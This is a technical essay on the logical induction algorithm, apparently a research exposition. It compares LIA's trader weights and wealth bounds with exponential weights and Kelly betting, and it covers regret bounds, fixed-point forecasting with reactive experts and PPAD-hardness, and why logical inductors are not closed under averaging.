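This protection does not cover the days before trader k joins. Trader 1,000 might buy a million shares of some theorem every day from the start, while no trader in the pool deals in it and its price is 0. It would be 999 million ahead before its orders first affected LIA's prices. This early profit is still finite, so the criterion holds, but the wealth bound does not limit it.

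### How the order of the list matters

The bound doubles with each step down the list, and useful traders are unlikely to be near the top. The millionth trader's bound has more than 300,000 digits. Even a short program can be that far down, since there are about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order of the list open and note that LIA's running time depends heavily on it. The order also affects the wealth bounds and the day each trader joins.

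The proof doesn't need weights that shrink this fast, as long as they are positive and computable and the pool's greatest possible loss stays finite. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses weights that shrink much more slowly in a generalisation of LIA. Its forecaster predicts a sequence of observations, such as sensor readings, and competes against "gamblers" that bet on the whole future of the sequence. The forecaster "dominates" a gambler if the gambler can't make an infinite profit without also risking an infinite loss. Like the logical induction criterion, this definition gives no numerical bounds.

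Kosoy's construction also makes a copy of each gambler for each budget and combines the copies into a weighted pool. Let uⱼ be the weight of gambler j and v_c the weight of budget c. If the bets have a common limit on their size, all the gamblers can be in the pool from the start. The steps of the proof then give an explicit bound for any gambler k whose losses always stay below b:

profit of gambler k ≤ (Σⱼ Σ_c uⱼ × v_c × c) / (uₖ × Σ_{c ≥ b} v_c).

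The numerator is the most the whole pool could lose, and the denominator is the total weight of all the copies that follow gambler k exactly. The prior weight uₖ is in the denominator, so a gambler with half the weight has twice the limit.

With LIA's weights, this formula gives 2^(k+b), two-thirds of LIA's own limit for such a trader. LIA's limit is higher because LIA has to find its prices by search, and rounding them lets the pool gain up to 1 in total. Kosoy's forecaster doesn't have to compute its prices, so it can use an exact fixed point, at which the pool never gains anything.

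Kosoy's own choice of weights is 1/k² for the k-th gambler and 1/c³ for budget c. The limits for a trader or gambler that never loses as much as 1 are then very different:

| Place in the list | LIA's limit | Limit with Kosoy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 225 |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10³⁰ | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10³⁰¹ | 2.3 million |

As with an infinite list of experts, weights that shrink more slowly help most with traders far down the list, but they can't produce one limit on profit that holds for every trader. Such a limit is unrealistic anyway, because a trader's program can contain any list of true sentences, however hard they are to prove, and the trader can profit by buying whichever of them LIA still prices low.

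### Comparison with exponential weights

The regret bound for exponential weights under log loss holds because no expert's term can be larger than the whole sum. LIA's wealth bound holds for the same reason. A copy's wealth is its budget plus its profit. After weighting, the copies' starting wealth totals 2, and the pool gains less than 1, so their total wealth stays below 3. No copy's wealth is ever negative in a plausible world, so no copy's weighted wealth can exceed the pool's total.

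The copy of trader 3 with a budget of 2 starts with 2/32 of a unit, which is 1/32 of the pool's money. It can never have more than 3 units, so its money can grow by a factor of at most 48. In general, the maximum factor is 1.5 divided by the copy's initial share. For a gambler who divides a fortune among experts, the corresponding factor is 1/wₖ. The 1.5 again comes from rounding, and with an exact fixed point the two factors would be the same. To compare LIA with a regret bound, we must also convert the expert into a trader so that we can measure its profit.

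Exponential weights cuts an expert's weight after every loss, whereas LIA keeps the weight of trader k's copy with budget b fixed at 2^(−k−b), and copies stop trading as their budgets run out. If trader k's lowest total so far is −L, for some whole number L, then the copies with budgets up to L have stopped, and those still trading have a combined weight of 2^(−k−L). Exponential weights with learning rate η = ln 2 would give the same weight to an expert with prior weight 2⁻ᵏ and total loss L.

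But L is the trader's lowest point, while an expert's total loss keeps adding up. A trader that is 100 ahead in every plausible world can lose 50 without any of its copies stopping. Success also doesn't automatically increase a trader's orders, since Budgeter can only reduce them. A trader that has done well gains influence over prices only if its strategy is to bet more.

The bigger difference is that exponential weights averages the experts' forecasts, whereas LIA's prices have to balance the traders' orders. The two methods can give the same result. Suppose that, at price p, one trader orders 0.9 − p shares of φ and another orders 0.2 − p, with equal weights. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.55, which is also the average of 0.9 and 0.2. If the first trader orders 3 × (0.9 − p) instead, the price is 0.725. A trader's influence thus depends on how much it bets as well as on its prior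 weight.

Averaging breaks down when traders bet on how sentences are related. Take three traders with equal weights, and let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not φ":

- The first trader orders 0.9 − p shares of φ.
- The second trader orders 0.5 − q shares of "not φ".
- The third trader has no view on φ and orders 2 × (1 − p − q) shares of each.

Without the third trader, the prices would be 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4. Adding it lowers the prices at which the orders cancel to 0.74 and 0.34, which add up to 1.08. The price of 0.74 for φ can't be an average of forecasts, because the third trader makes no forecast and the only forecast for φ is 0.9.

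At these prices the first trader buys 0.16 of a share of φ, the second buys 0.16 of a share of "not φ", and the third sells both. The pool's net order is zero, so MarketMaker's condition holds, but money still moves between the traders. The third trader receives 0.1728 for the shares and will owe 0.16 on them, so it is sure to gain 0.0128, which the other two lose between them. If those two keep trading this way, their small-budget copies will eventually run out of money. The pool therefore corrects itself through trades between its members, even though as a whole it makes almost nothing.

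### Whether LIA is an ensemble method

An ensemble method combines several predictors, usually in the hope of predicting better than they do individually. Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA similarly. It simulates an economy of traders, and TradingFirm combines them into a "supertrader" that exploits the market if any efficiently computable trader can. The weights, budgets and bounds support this reading because they work much as they do for a panel of experts.

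One objection to calling the traders an ensemble is that they are better seen as a model class, the set of patterns a learning method can pick up. A member of an ordinary ensemble could make the predictions by itself, though less well, whereas most traders give no forecasts, and a typical trader only bets against one kind of mistake.

The proof that LIA meets the criterion also depends on the list of traders being infinite, which has little to do with combining advice. If LIA stopped admitting new traders after day 10¹⁰⁰, every price up to that day would be the same, so nobody could notice the difference in practice. Yet the proof would fail, because it requires every e.c. trader to join at some point. On this view, the criterion reflects which traders are on the list and has little bearing on whether pooling them gives good prices in any period that matters.

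The objection applies to the criterion but not to the wealth bound. If the list stopped at trader N, each of the first N traders would still face the same limit on its profit, and LIA's prices would still have any desirable properties those traders can enforce. The bound comes from the weights and budgets, so it is a result about pooling in the same sense as the bounds for exponential weights. Its usefulness depends on whether the traders that matter come early in the list, and the published algorithm leaves the order to whoever writes the list.

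## A forecaster turned trader, and when bounded profit means bounded regret

The logical induction criterion limits what traders can earn, and its definition does not involve regret. It also seems to require the learner to combine every efficient forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues encourage this reading when they compare their method with Solomonoff's, in which a predictor consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalises the complicated ones. To find out whether the criterion also limits regret, one can turn a forecaster into a trader and compare the trader's profit with the learner's regret.

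Suppose a program names one sentence a day and gives a forecast q for it. Let p be the learner's price for that sentence on that day, which serves as the learner's forecast when we calculate its regret, and let x be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A rule for how many shares to buy turns the program into a trader, and different rules give very different bounds on regret.

### Buying the difference

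The simplest rule is to buy q − p shares, which means selling when the price is above the forecast. The day's profit is (q − p)(x − p), and multiplying out the squares shows that

(q − p)(x − p) = ½[(p − x)² − (q − x)² + (p − q)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the price's squared loss minus the forecaster's, which is the day's regret. Adding up the days gives

profit = ½ × (regret + the sum of (p − q)² over all days).

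The sum of squares is never negative, so the squared-loss regret is at most twice the profit. For example, if the trader's profit never exceeds 100, the regret never exceeds 200.

A limit on profit also rules out some prices that a limit on regret allows. Suppose the claims are alternately true and false, the forecaster always gives p = 0.6 and the price is always q = 0.4. The forecaster and the prices have the same total squared loss over each pair of claims, so the regret keeps returning to zero. The trader gains 0.12 on each true claim and loses 0.08 on each false one, so its profit grows without limit. More generally, if the prices' total squared loss never falls more than a fixed amount below the forecaster's, a limit on profit keeps the sum of (p − q)² finite, and the prices must converge to the forecasts.

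This trader's weakness is that it bets the same amount however much it has already lost. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.1 every day, the price is 0.9, and the first 1,000 claims are all true. The trader loses 0.08 a day, or 80 in total. By then, the copies of this trader in LIA with budgets up to 80 have permanently stopped trading.

Suppose the claims turn false while the price stays at 0.9. The forecaster is then much better than the price, and the trader would gain 0.72 a day, but only copies with budgets above 80 can still place orders. If the trader is tenth on LIA's list, the wealth bound limits the profit of the copy with a budget of 81 to about 7 × 10²⁷. That copy would gain 0.72 a day, so the price could stay at 0.9 for about 10²⁸ days before the profit exceeded the bound.

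If the forecaster's bad spells keep getting longer, the trader's losses are unbounded. The trader then does not exploit the prices in the criterion's sense, even if its profits in the good spells are also unbounded, so applying the criterion to this trader gives no bound on the regret.

### Betting in proportion to wealth

A trader can avoid running out of money by betting less when it has less. Let it start with 1 unit of money, and let W be its current wealth. Each day it buys

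W(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) shares.

This multiplies its wealth by q/p if the claim is true and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if the claim is false. For example, with a wealth of 1, a forecast of 0.9 and a price of 0.5, the trader buys 1.6 shares for 0.8. It ends the day with 1.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

This rule is known as Kelly betting. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock derive it in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) as the order that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth for a bettor who believes the forecast q.

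When the claim is true, ln W rises by ln(q/p), which is the price's log loss minus the forecaster's. The same holds when it is false. So at all times

ln W = the log-loss regret of the prices towards the forecaster.

A regret of 4.6 corresponds to a wealth of about 100, and a regret of −4.6 to a wealth of about 0.01. Wealth can't be negative, and it stays above zero as long as every forecast is strictly between 0 and 1.

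This trader can recover from the bad start described above. Each of the 1,000 true claims divides its wealth by 9, and each false claim after that multiplies it by 9. After 1,000 false claims its wealth is back to 1, and a few days later it is much larger.

### Markets made up of forecasters

Beygelzimer and colleagues study a market in which every participant is a Kelly bettor and the price balances purchases and sales. The price is then the average of the participants' forecasts, weighted by their wealth. After each outcome, wealth moves between participants exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between hypotheses.

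Their regret bound follows from the identity for ln W. If participant i starts with a share wᵢ of all the money, its share after any number of rounds is wᵢeᴿ, where R is the regret relative to that participant. This share can't exceed 1, so R is at most ln(1/wᵢ), the same bound as for a Bayesian mixture.

They also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed forecasts spread at random between 0 and 1. After an event occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with forecasts near 2/3, and the distribution of wealth closely matched the Bayesian posterior. "Aggregate every forecaster" accurately describes a market like this. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending this idea to every sentence in a formal language.

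In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) use regret to work out which investors survive in a market with random outcomes. The logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, apart from a constant for their starting wealth. An investor therefore keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. An investor whose regret grows like ln T does well by the usual standards of online learning, but its market share still falls to zero when it competes with a Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the true one.

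The criterion is similarly strict. Suppose every claim is true and the learner uses Laplace's rule, so that the price of the t-th claim is t/(t + 1). After T claims, its log-loss regret relative to a forecaster that always assigns probability 1 is ln(T + 1). The regret per claim tends to zero, but the corresponding trader's wealth is T + 1, which grows without limit, and the trader can lose no more than the 1 unit it starts with. Laplace's rule therefore fails the criterion on this sequence, provided that each bet settles before the next one.

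### A regret bound for LIA

For LIA, the wealth bound turns the identity into a number. The copy of trader k with budget b makes a profit of less than 3 × 2^(k+b). A Kelly bettor that starts with 1 unit has made a profit of W − 1, so W is less than 1 + 3 × 2^(k+b), and

log-loss regret < ln(1 + 3 × 2^(k+b)).

Here b = 1 is enough, because the trader never loses its whole unit if its forecasts are strictly between 0 and 1.

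Suppose the trader is tenth on the list, its forecast is always 0.9, and the claims are all true. If LIA's price were stuck at 0.5, the trader's wealth would multiply by 1.8 each day, reaching about 3,750 after 14 days and 6,750 after 15. Its wealth has to stay below 1 + 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,145, so the price can stay at 0.5 for at most 14 days. The sharper limit for traders whose losses always stay below their budget reduces this to 13 days.

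The regret bound in this example is ln 6,145, or about 8.7. A Bayesian mixture that gives the same forecaster a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰ has a bound of about 6.9. The gap stays at about 1.8 for later traders, because LIA's bound for the kth trader is close to k ln 2 + ln 6. Even for the millionth trader, the bound is only about 693,000.

Betting in proportion to wealth also improves the bound on squared-loss regret. Suppose the trader buys W(q − p)/2 shares each day. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + v, where v = ½(q − p)(x − p). Since v is between −½ and ½, ln(1 + v) is at least v − v². By the identity for the first trader, v is a quarter of the day's squared-loss regret plus a quarter of (p − q)², and v² is at most a quarter of (p − q)². So ln W rises by at least a quarter of the day's regret, and the total squared-loss regret is at most 4 ln W.

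The table compares the three rules in the same example, assuming in each case that the trader is tenth on LIA's list and has a budget of 1.

| Shares bought | Limit on regret | Most days the price can stay at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| q − p | 12,288 (squared loss) | 30,719 |
| W(q − p)/2 | 35 (squared loss) | 91 |
| W(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) | 8.7 (log loss) | 14 |

Another trader can sometimes give a tighter limit than the Kelly bettor. In the earlier example, where 1,000 true claims are followed by false ones, the Kelly bettor's limit allows the price to stay at 0.9 for 1,003 days after the change. The limit from the trader that buys W(q − p)/2 shares is only 161 days, because that trader lost much less during the bad start.

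These limits apply only from day k, when the trader joins the pool, so the trader should do nothing until then and start with 1 unit. Its program has to contain the starting day, and changing the program can change its place on the list, and so change k. Choosing a late starting day can solve this. A day such as 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, so if shorter programs come first, the program's position on the list can be well below 10¹⁰⁰.

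The regret before day k has no such limit, whereas a Bayesian mixture's bound holds from the first round.

### Prices close to 0 and 1

The Kelly order has p(1 − p) in its denominator, so it grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. Logical induction doesn't allow such orders. Garrabrant and colleagues build traders' orders from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two values, and they allow division only by a quantity that is at least 1. This keeps the orders continuous and finite at every price.

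To avoid the problem, the trader can choose a small number ε, such as 0.01, and calculate its order as if any price below ε were ε and any price above 1 − ε were 1 − ε. It does the same with its own forecasts. The divisor is then at least ε(1 − ε), and rescaling makes it at least 1.

The trader profits at least as much at the real prices as it would at the capped prices. If the real price is below ε, the trader never sells, and it pays less than ε for each share it buys. If the real price is above 1 − ε, it never buys, and it receives more than 1 − ε for each share it sells. So its wealth is at least e to the power of the capped prices' regret, and the bound holds for the capped prices.

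The log-loss bound can't hold for the actual prices without a change like this. A logical inductor can meet the criterion even if it gives a true sentence a price of 0 on one day, which makes its total log loss infinite from then on. Squared loss never exceeds 1, so the trader that buys W(q − p)/2 shares needs no cap and limits the regret of the actual prices.

A fixed cap penalises a forecaster that always gives 1 and is always right, because replacing each 1 by 0.99 adds about 0.01 to its loss every day. If the margin ε is instead 1/n² on day n, from day 2 onwards, the added loss never totals more than ln 2, or about 0.69. For the tenth trader, the capped prices' regret relative to the original forecaster is then at most about 9.4.

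### Efficient forecasts and prompt settlement

The forecaster must also be efficient, because the criterion covers only efficiently computable traders. Computing W adds little to the running time, since W is a product with one short factor for each past bet. A forecaster that needs exponential time may predict much better than every efficient one, and the criterion does not bound regret relative to it.

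The trader can't calculate W until its earlier bets have settled, so each bet must settle before the next one. This involves two requirements:

- The deductive process must have revealed enough to fix the answer. Otherwise there is still a plausible world in which the trader lost the bet, and Budgeter takes that world into account.
- The trader's program must be able to work out the answer in polynomial time, because LIA gives the program only the number of the day, without the list of theorems revealed so far.

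When there is a new claim every day, the second requirement implies that some efficient forecaster is right every day. If a program can work out yesterday's answer in polynomial time, it can also work out today's, because a polynomial in n + 1 is also a polynomial in n. The learner's prices must therefore approach the truth, however good or bad the other forecasters are. The bound for trader 10 can still be useful, because the perfect forecaster may be much further down LIA's list.

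The requirement is less restrictive if the claims are far apart. Suppose the forecaster makes predictions only on days 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the previous one. An answer that takes exponential time to find on one forecast day can then be easy to find by the next. Garrabrant and colleagues use a condition of this kind in a theorem on unbiasedness. If a polynomial-time program can determine whether each claim is true before the learner has to price the next, the average difference between price and truth tends to zero, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

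The bounds above do give a number for LIA, but it is a number of forecasts, not days. Fourteen bad prices are few, but even the fourth forecast in this sequence falls on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits.

Daily settlement is more natural when the claims are about observations. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, and the deductive process could report what the camera recorded. If the traders' programs could also read the bits recorded so far, each bit would be settled the next day, and no program would have to calculate it in advance. The proof of the wealth bound would still work, and LIA would then have much the same guarantee as exponential weights, apart from the delay before each trader joins.

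### What the criterion guarantees about regret

The criterion limits regret when forecasts are efficient, prices are capped and settlement is prompt. A Kelly bettor's losses are bounded, so if its wealth could grow without limit, it would exploit the prices, which the criterion rules out. Its wealth therefore has an upper bound, and the logarithm of that bound limits the regret, however long the forecasting continues. This holds for every forecaster that meets the conditions, even one that falls far behind at first. But the limit may differ for each forecaster and each logical inductor, and the criterion doesn't determine its size.

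In the example where every claim is true and the tenth trader's forecast is always 0.9, LIA's regret from day 10 onwards is less than 8.7. If LIA's price for each day's claim were changed to 0.5 from day 10 to day 1,000,000, and nothing else changed, the new prices would still meet the criterion, because they differ from LIA's on only finitely many days. But their regret by day 1,000,000 would be about 588,000. A proof that uses only the criterion applies to both sets of prices, so it can't establish the bound of 8.7, which depends on LIA's weights and budgets and on the trader's place in the list.

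### Turning a trader back into a forecaster

The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose a trader bets on one claim a day, its bets settle promptly, and it never risks its whole wealth. If it buys s × W shares at price p, its wealth changes exactly as if it were a Kelly bettor with the forecast

r = p + s × p(1 − p).

For example, a trader that buys half a share per unit of wealth at a price of 0.4 has an implied forecast of 0.52. The trader ends up with 0.52/0.4 = 1.3 times its initial wealth if the claim is true, and 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 times if it is false.

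Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this conversion in a proof about a variant of Solomonoff's predictor. The proof takes a bettor that tries to profit from a consistent error in the predictor's forecasts and converts that bettor into a rival forecaster. The predictor dominates the rival, which limits the bettor's winnings, and Kusum concludes that the average error tends to zero. Kusum notes that every outcome in this setting is known before the next prediction, whereas logical induction needs a separate condition on feedback.

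For single claims that settle promptly, then, one can reasonably read the criterion as "aggregate every efficient forecaster", as long as a forecaster may look at the current price before forecasting. This reading is too narrow for traders that bet on several sentences at once, such as one that trades φ and "not φ" together, because no forecast for φ alone would reproduce their bets.

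## Experts that react to the pooled forecast

Ordinary experts have to forecast before the learner does, whereas a trader's order in logical induction can depend on the day's price. Experts that react to the learner's forecast would be useful in ordinary forecasting too. Vovk (2007) points out in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* that people tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so a useful expert for a human forecaster would move each forecast towards 0.5.

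### A forecast that the pool would leave unchanged

Jessica Taylor, one of the co-authors of *Logical Induction*, suggested a way to combine experts that react to the learner's forecast, which *Online Learning 1* describes on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. Each expert is a continuous map c that turns any forecast p into a corrected forecast c(p). An ordinary expert, which ignores the learner, is a map that gives the same answer for every p. The learner keeps a weight for each of N experts, with the weights adding up to 1, and announces a forecast that satisfies

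p = w₁c₁(p) + w₂c₂(p) + … + w_N c_N(p).

This p is a fixed point of the weighted map, so the experts' corrections cancel out. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists, even if p is a list of probabilities for many claims at once. MarketMaker relies on the same theorem to set LIA's prices.

For example, suppose there is one claim a day and two experts. Expert A moves every forecast halfway towards 0.5, so its map is p/2 + 1/4. Expert B moves every forecast halfway towards 1, so its map is p/2 + 1/2. If B has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, the fixed point satisfies

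p = p/2 + 1/4 + w/4, which gives p = (1 + w)/2.

With equal weights, the learner announces 0.75. A corrects this to 0.625 and B to 0.875, which again average to 0.75.

The learner then updates the weights by exponentiated gradient, a variant of exponential weights that uses the slope of the loss at the learner's own forecast. Under squared loss, this slope is 2(p − y). The learner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × slope × that expert's corrected forecast) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the claim is true, the slope at a forecast of 0.75 is −0.5. With η = 1, B's weight rises to 0.53, and the next forecast is 0.77.

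If all the claims are true, B's weight approaches 1 and so does the forecast. If a random 60% of them are true and η is small, the forecast drifts to about 0.6 and stays near it. At 0.6, A gives 0.55 and B gives 0.8, and neither correction reduces the average loss.

### The regret bound

Once the learner has found p, each expert's correction is a number, qₖ = cₖ(p). The learner's forecast is the weighted average of these numbers, as it would be if the experts had announced them in advance.

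The loss is convex, so its graph lies on or above its tangent at p. If s is the slope at p, then for every expert k

loss(p) − loss(qₖ) ≤ s × p − s × qₖ.

The right-hand side is a difference between two linear losses. Because p is the weighted average of the corrections, s × p is the weighted average of the experts' linear losses. The usual proof for exponential weights therefore applies to the linear losses, and over T rounds it gives

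regret towards every correction ≤ G × √(T ln N / 2),

where G is the largest possible gap between two experts' linear losses in a single round. Under squared loss, s is between −2 and 2, so G is at most 2. For 16 corrections and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 74. In the example with A and B, the corrections always differ by 0.25, so G is at most 0.5 and the bound for 1,000 rounds is 9.3.

Regret is defined slightly differently here, as the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had applied the same correction to all its forecasts. If the learner is consistently overconfident, a correction towards the middle would have reduced its loss, so its regret relative to that correction keeps growing.

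Hazan and Kale published essentially the same algorithm in 2007, in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms*, nine years before *Logical Induction*. They also showed that the learner doesn't need an exact fixed point. An error of 1/√t in round t is small enough, because these errors add up to less than 2√T over T rounds.

The constant regret bounds for log loss and squared loss also carry over, since their proofs require only that the forecast be the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. Under log loss, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and its regret towards each of N corrections is at most ln N. The fixed point is then the price at which purchases equal sales among Kelly bettors whose forecasts are the corrections and whose shares of the total wealth are the weights.

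Vovk reached the same ln N bound by a different method, defensive forecasting. For squared loss, the learner tracks the sum of exp(2 × regret) over the experts, which starts at N. Vovk proves that there is always a forecast for which this sum doesn't grow, whether the claim turns out true or false. No single term can then exceed N, so the regret towards each expert is at most ½ ln N, the same as the best bound for experts that can't see the learner's forecast.

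Vovk wasn't sure whether the older method of combining experts could handle experts that react. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) later adapted both methods to advice that depends on the learner's decision, with the same guarantees as for ordinary experts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) uses defensive forecasting to derive simple algorithms for several other prediction problems, including calibration.

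The bounds require continuous corrections, for the same reason that traders' strategies must be continuous. Suppose an expert corrects the learner's forecast to 1 when it is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and an opponent makes each claim true exactly when the learner's forecast is below 0.5. The expert is then always right, while the learner's squared loss is at least 0.25 in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the learner's regret relative to this expert is at least 250.

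### Internal and swap regret

Game theorists had already studied regret towards corrections for a learner who assigns a probability to each of N actions and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The learner's internal regret is the largest reduction in loss it could have achieved by replacing one particular action with another every time. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the example "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Swap regret is the largest reduction when the learner can replace several actions at once, according to any function from actions to actions. It is at most N times the internal regret.

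A learner can have no regret towards any single action and still have large swap regret. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three actions, in which the following rounds repeat forever.

| Round | Action that pays 1 | Learner's action | Action after swapping 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

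The learner earns 1 every three rounds, and so would anyone who always chose the same action. But if the learner had swapped actions 1 and 2 throughout, it would have earned 1 in every round.

Blum and Mansour's algorithm runs one copy of exponential weights for each action. The copy for action i recommends how to redistribute the probability that the learner would give to i. These recommendations form the rows of a table Q, and the learner chooses its probabilities p so that p = pQ, meaning that the redistribution leaves p unchanged. This is again a fixed point, but the map is linear, so the learner only has to solve linear equations. With two actions, suppose the copy for action 1 recommends probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the copy for action 2 recommends 0.4 and 0.6. Then p₁ = 0.7p₁ + 0.4(1 − p₁), so p₁ is 4/7.

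Blum and Mansour's algorithm has swap regret of order √(TN ln N). The fixed-point learner would achieve the same order if it treated each of the Nᴺ possible swaps as a separate correction, because ln(Nᴺ) = N ln N. But with 10 actions it would need 10 billion weights, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs 100.

### The cost of finding a fixed point

With one claim per round, a fixed point is easy to approximate even if the map isn't linear. The weighted correction can't lower a forecast of 0 or raise a forecast of 1, so the learner can test the midpoint, keep the half of the interval in which the correction changes direction, and repeat. In twenty steps, the learner can locate a fixed point to within a millionth.

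This method fails when p is a list of probabilities for many claims, because the direction of the correction at one point no longer shows which half of the space to discard. Searching a grid instead takes far too long, since 10 values for each of 100 claims give 10¹⁰⁰ points.

Finding approximate fixed points in many dimensions is PPAD-hard. Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 as a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard problem in the class uses a huge network of one-way links. Each node has at most one link in and at most one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find its end or either end of any other path. A short program can compute the neighbours of any node, but a network whose nodes are strings of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the path to its end may take almost that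 many steps.

One proof of Brouwer's theorem follows such a path through a fine grid until it reaches a point that the map barely moves. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Nash's proof that equilibria exist uses a continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria. If one of the corrections is this map, a learner that can find its fixed points can also find Nash equilibria, and computer scientists generally doubt that any fast algorithm can do so.

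Hazan and Kale prove that a cleverer algorithm can't avoid this difficulty. Suppose a learner announces a point in each round and has low regret towards a correction c. Whenever its point x is more than ε away from c(x), an opponent chooses a linear payoff that rewards moving from x towards c(x). The correction then gains more than ε over the learner in that round. If the learner's regret after T rounds never exceeds √T, this can't continue for more than 1/ε² rounds before the learner announces an approximate fixed point. A fast learner with low regret would therefore also be a fast way to find an approximate fixed point.

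Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) prove in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* that competing with all corrections given by polynomials of degree 2 is already PPAD-hard if the learner has to announce a point in a cube.

### Announcing a forecast at random

In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post, Taylor suggested that the learner could draw its forecast at random from a distribution on which the pooled correction has almost no effect on average. Taylor hadn't worked out the details, but expected this to take only polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper independently developed this idea, which they call a fixed point in expectation, and found a very simple way to compute one. The learner starts with any forecast x₁, applies the pooled correction repeatedly to get x₂, x₃ and so on up to x_K, and then picks one of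 these K forecasts with equal probability. The average change that the correction would make is

[(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_{K+1} − x_K)] / K = (x_{K+1} − x₁) / K,

which is close to zero when K is large. *Beyond Normal Form*, a later chapter of the tutorial by Anagnostides and colleagues, notes that this works even for discontinuous maps, which may not have a true fixed point.

The same cancellation works for any loss between 0 and 1, so the pooled correction can't reduce the learner's expected loss by more than 1/K per round. Adding this over T rounds to the bound for exponential weights gives an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) + T/K. For 16 corrections, 1,000 rounds and K = 1,000, this bound is about 38, and the learner only has to apply the pooled correction about 1,000 times per round.

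With this method, reducing the average change to 2⁻ⁿ, the precision that MarketMaker needs on day n, would take about 2ⁿ steps. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n and in the number of dimensions. It controls the average change in the forecast, which is enough for linear losses.

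The randomised guarantee is weaker than the original one. For example, if the correction replaces p with 1 − p, a learner starting from 0.9 announces 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Its expected squared loss is 0.41 whether the claim is true or false. Applying the correction can't reduce that loss, but announcing the fixed point, 0.5, would give a loss of only 0.25.

The outcome must also be fixed before the learner draws its forecast. Suppose the claim is "the forecast announced today is below 0.5". If the learner announces 0.9, the claim is false, and if it announces 0.1, the claim is true. Its loss is 0.81 either way, whereas the corrected forecast has a loss of 0.01. Arithmetic can express claims like this about any computable sequence of prices, so they matter for logical induction. Taylor thought the same technique should give a randomised "logical inductor" that runs in quasipolynomial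 time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. It would satisfy a weaker property than the logical induction criterion.

### Averaging two logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant showed in *the set of logical inductors is not convex* that it isn't. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

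The proof starts with any logical inductor P over Peano arithmetic. For each day n, let φₙ be the sentence "P's price for φₙ on day n is below 1/2". If P's price for φₙ were clearly below 1/2 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying φₙ on those days, since those sentences would all be true. If the price were clearly above 1/2 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling them. P's price for φₙ therefore tends to 1/2.

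The exact price on day n is still either below 1/2 or not, and anyone with enough time can compute it and learn whether φₙ is true. Let f(n) be the time this takes. Garrabrant builds a second logical inductor, P′, in the same way as LIA but with a larger class of traders, which may run in time polynomial in f(n) instead of n. This class includes all the efficiently computable traders, so P′ also meets the criterion. It also includes traders that have enough time on day n to work out whether φₙ is true, so the price of φₙ under P′ tends to 1 when φₙ is true and to 0 when it is false.

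The average of the two prices is then close to 3/4 for a true sentence and close to 1/4 for a false one. An efficiently computable trader can't work out in time whether φₙ is true, but it can infer this from the average price. It buys one share of φₙ when the average is near 3/4, or sells one when it is near 1/4, and waits for the sentence to settle before betting again. Apart from a finite number of early mistakes, each bet earns about 1/4. The trader never has more than one bet open, so its losses are bounded while its profit grows without limit. The averaged prices therefore fail the criterion.

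Eisenstat then asked whether the limits of logical inductors' prices form a convex set. A reply in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* explains that they don't. Each logical inductor is computable, so there are only countably many, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The reply leaves open whether averages with computable weights are always limits of logical inductors.

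Under log loss, by contrast, an equal mixture of two forecasters has regret of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, relative to each, because it dominates both with c = 1/2. If two predictors dominate a third, so does their mixture.

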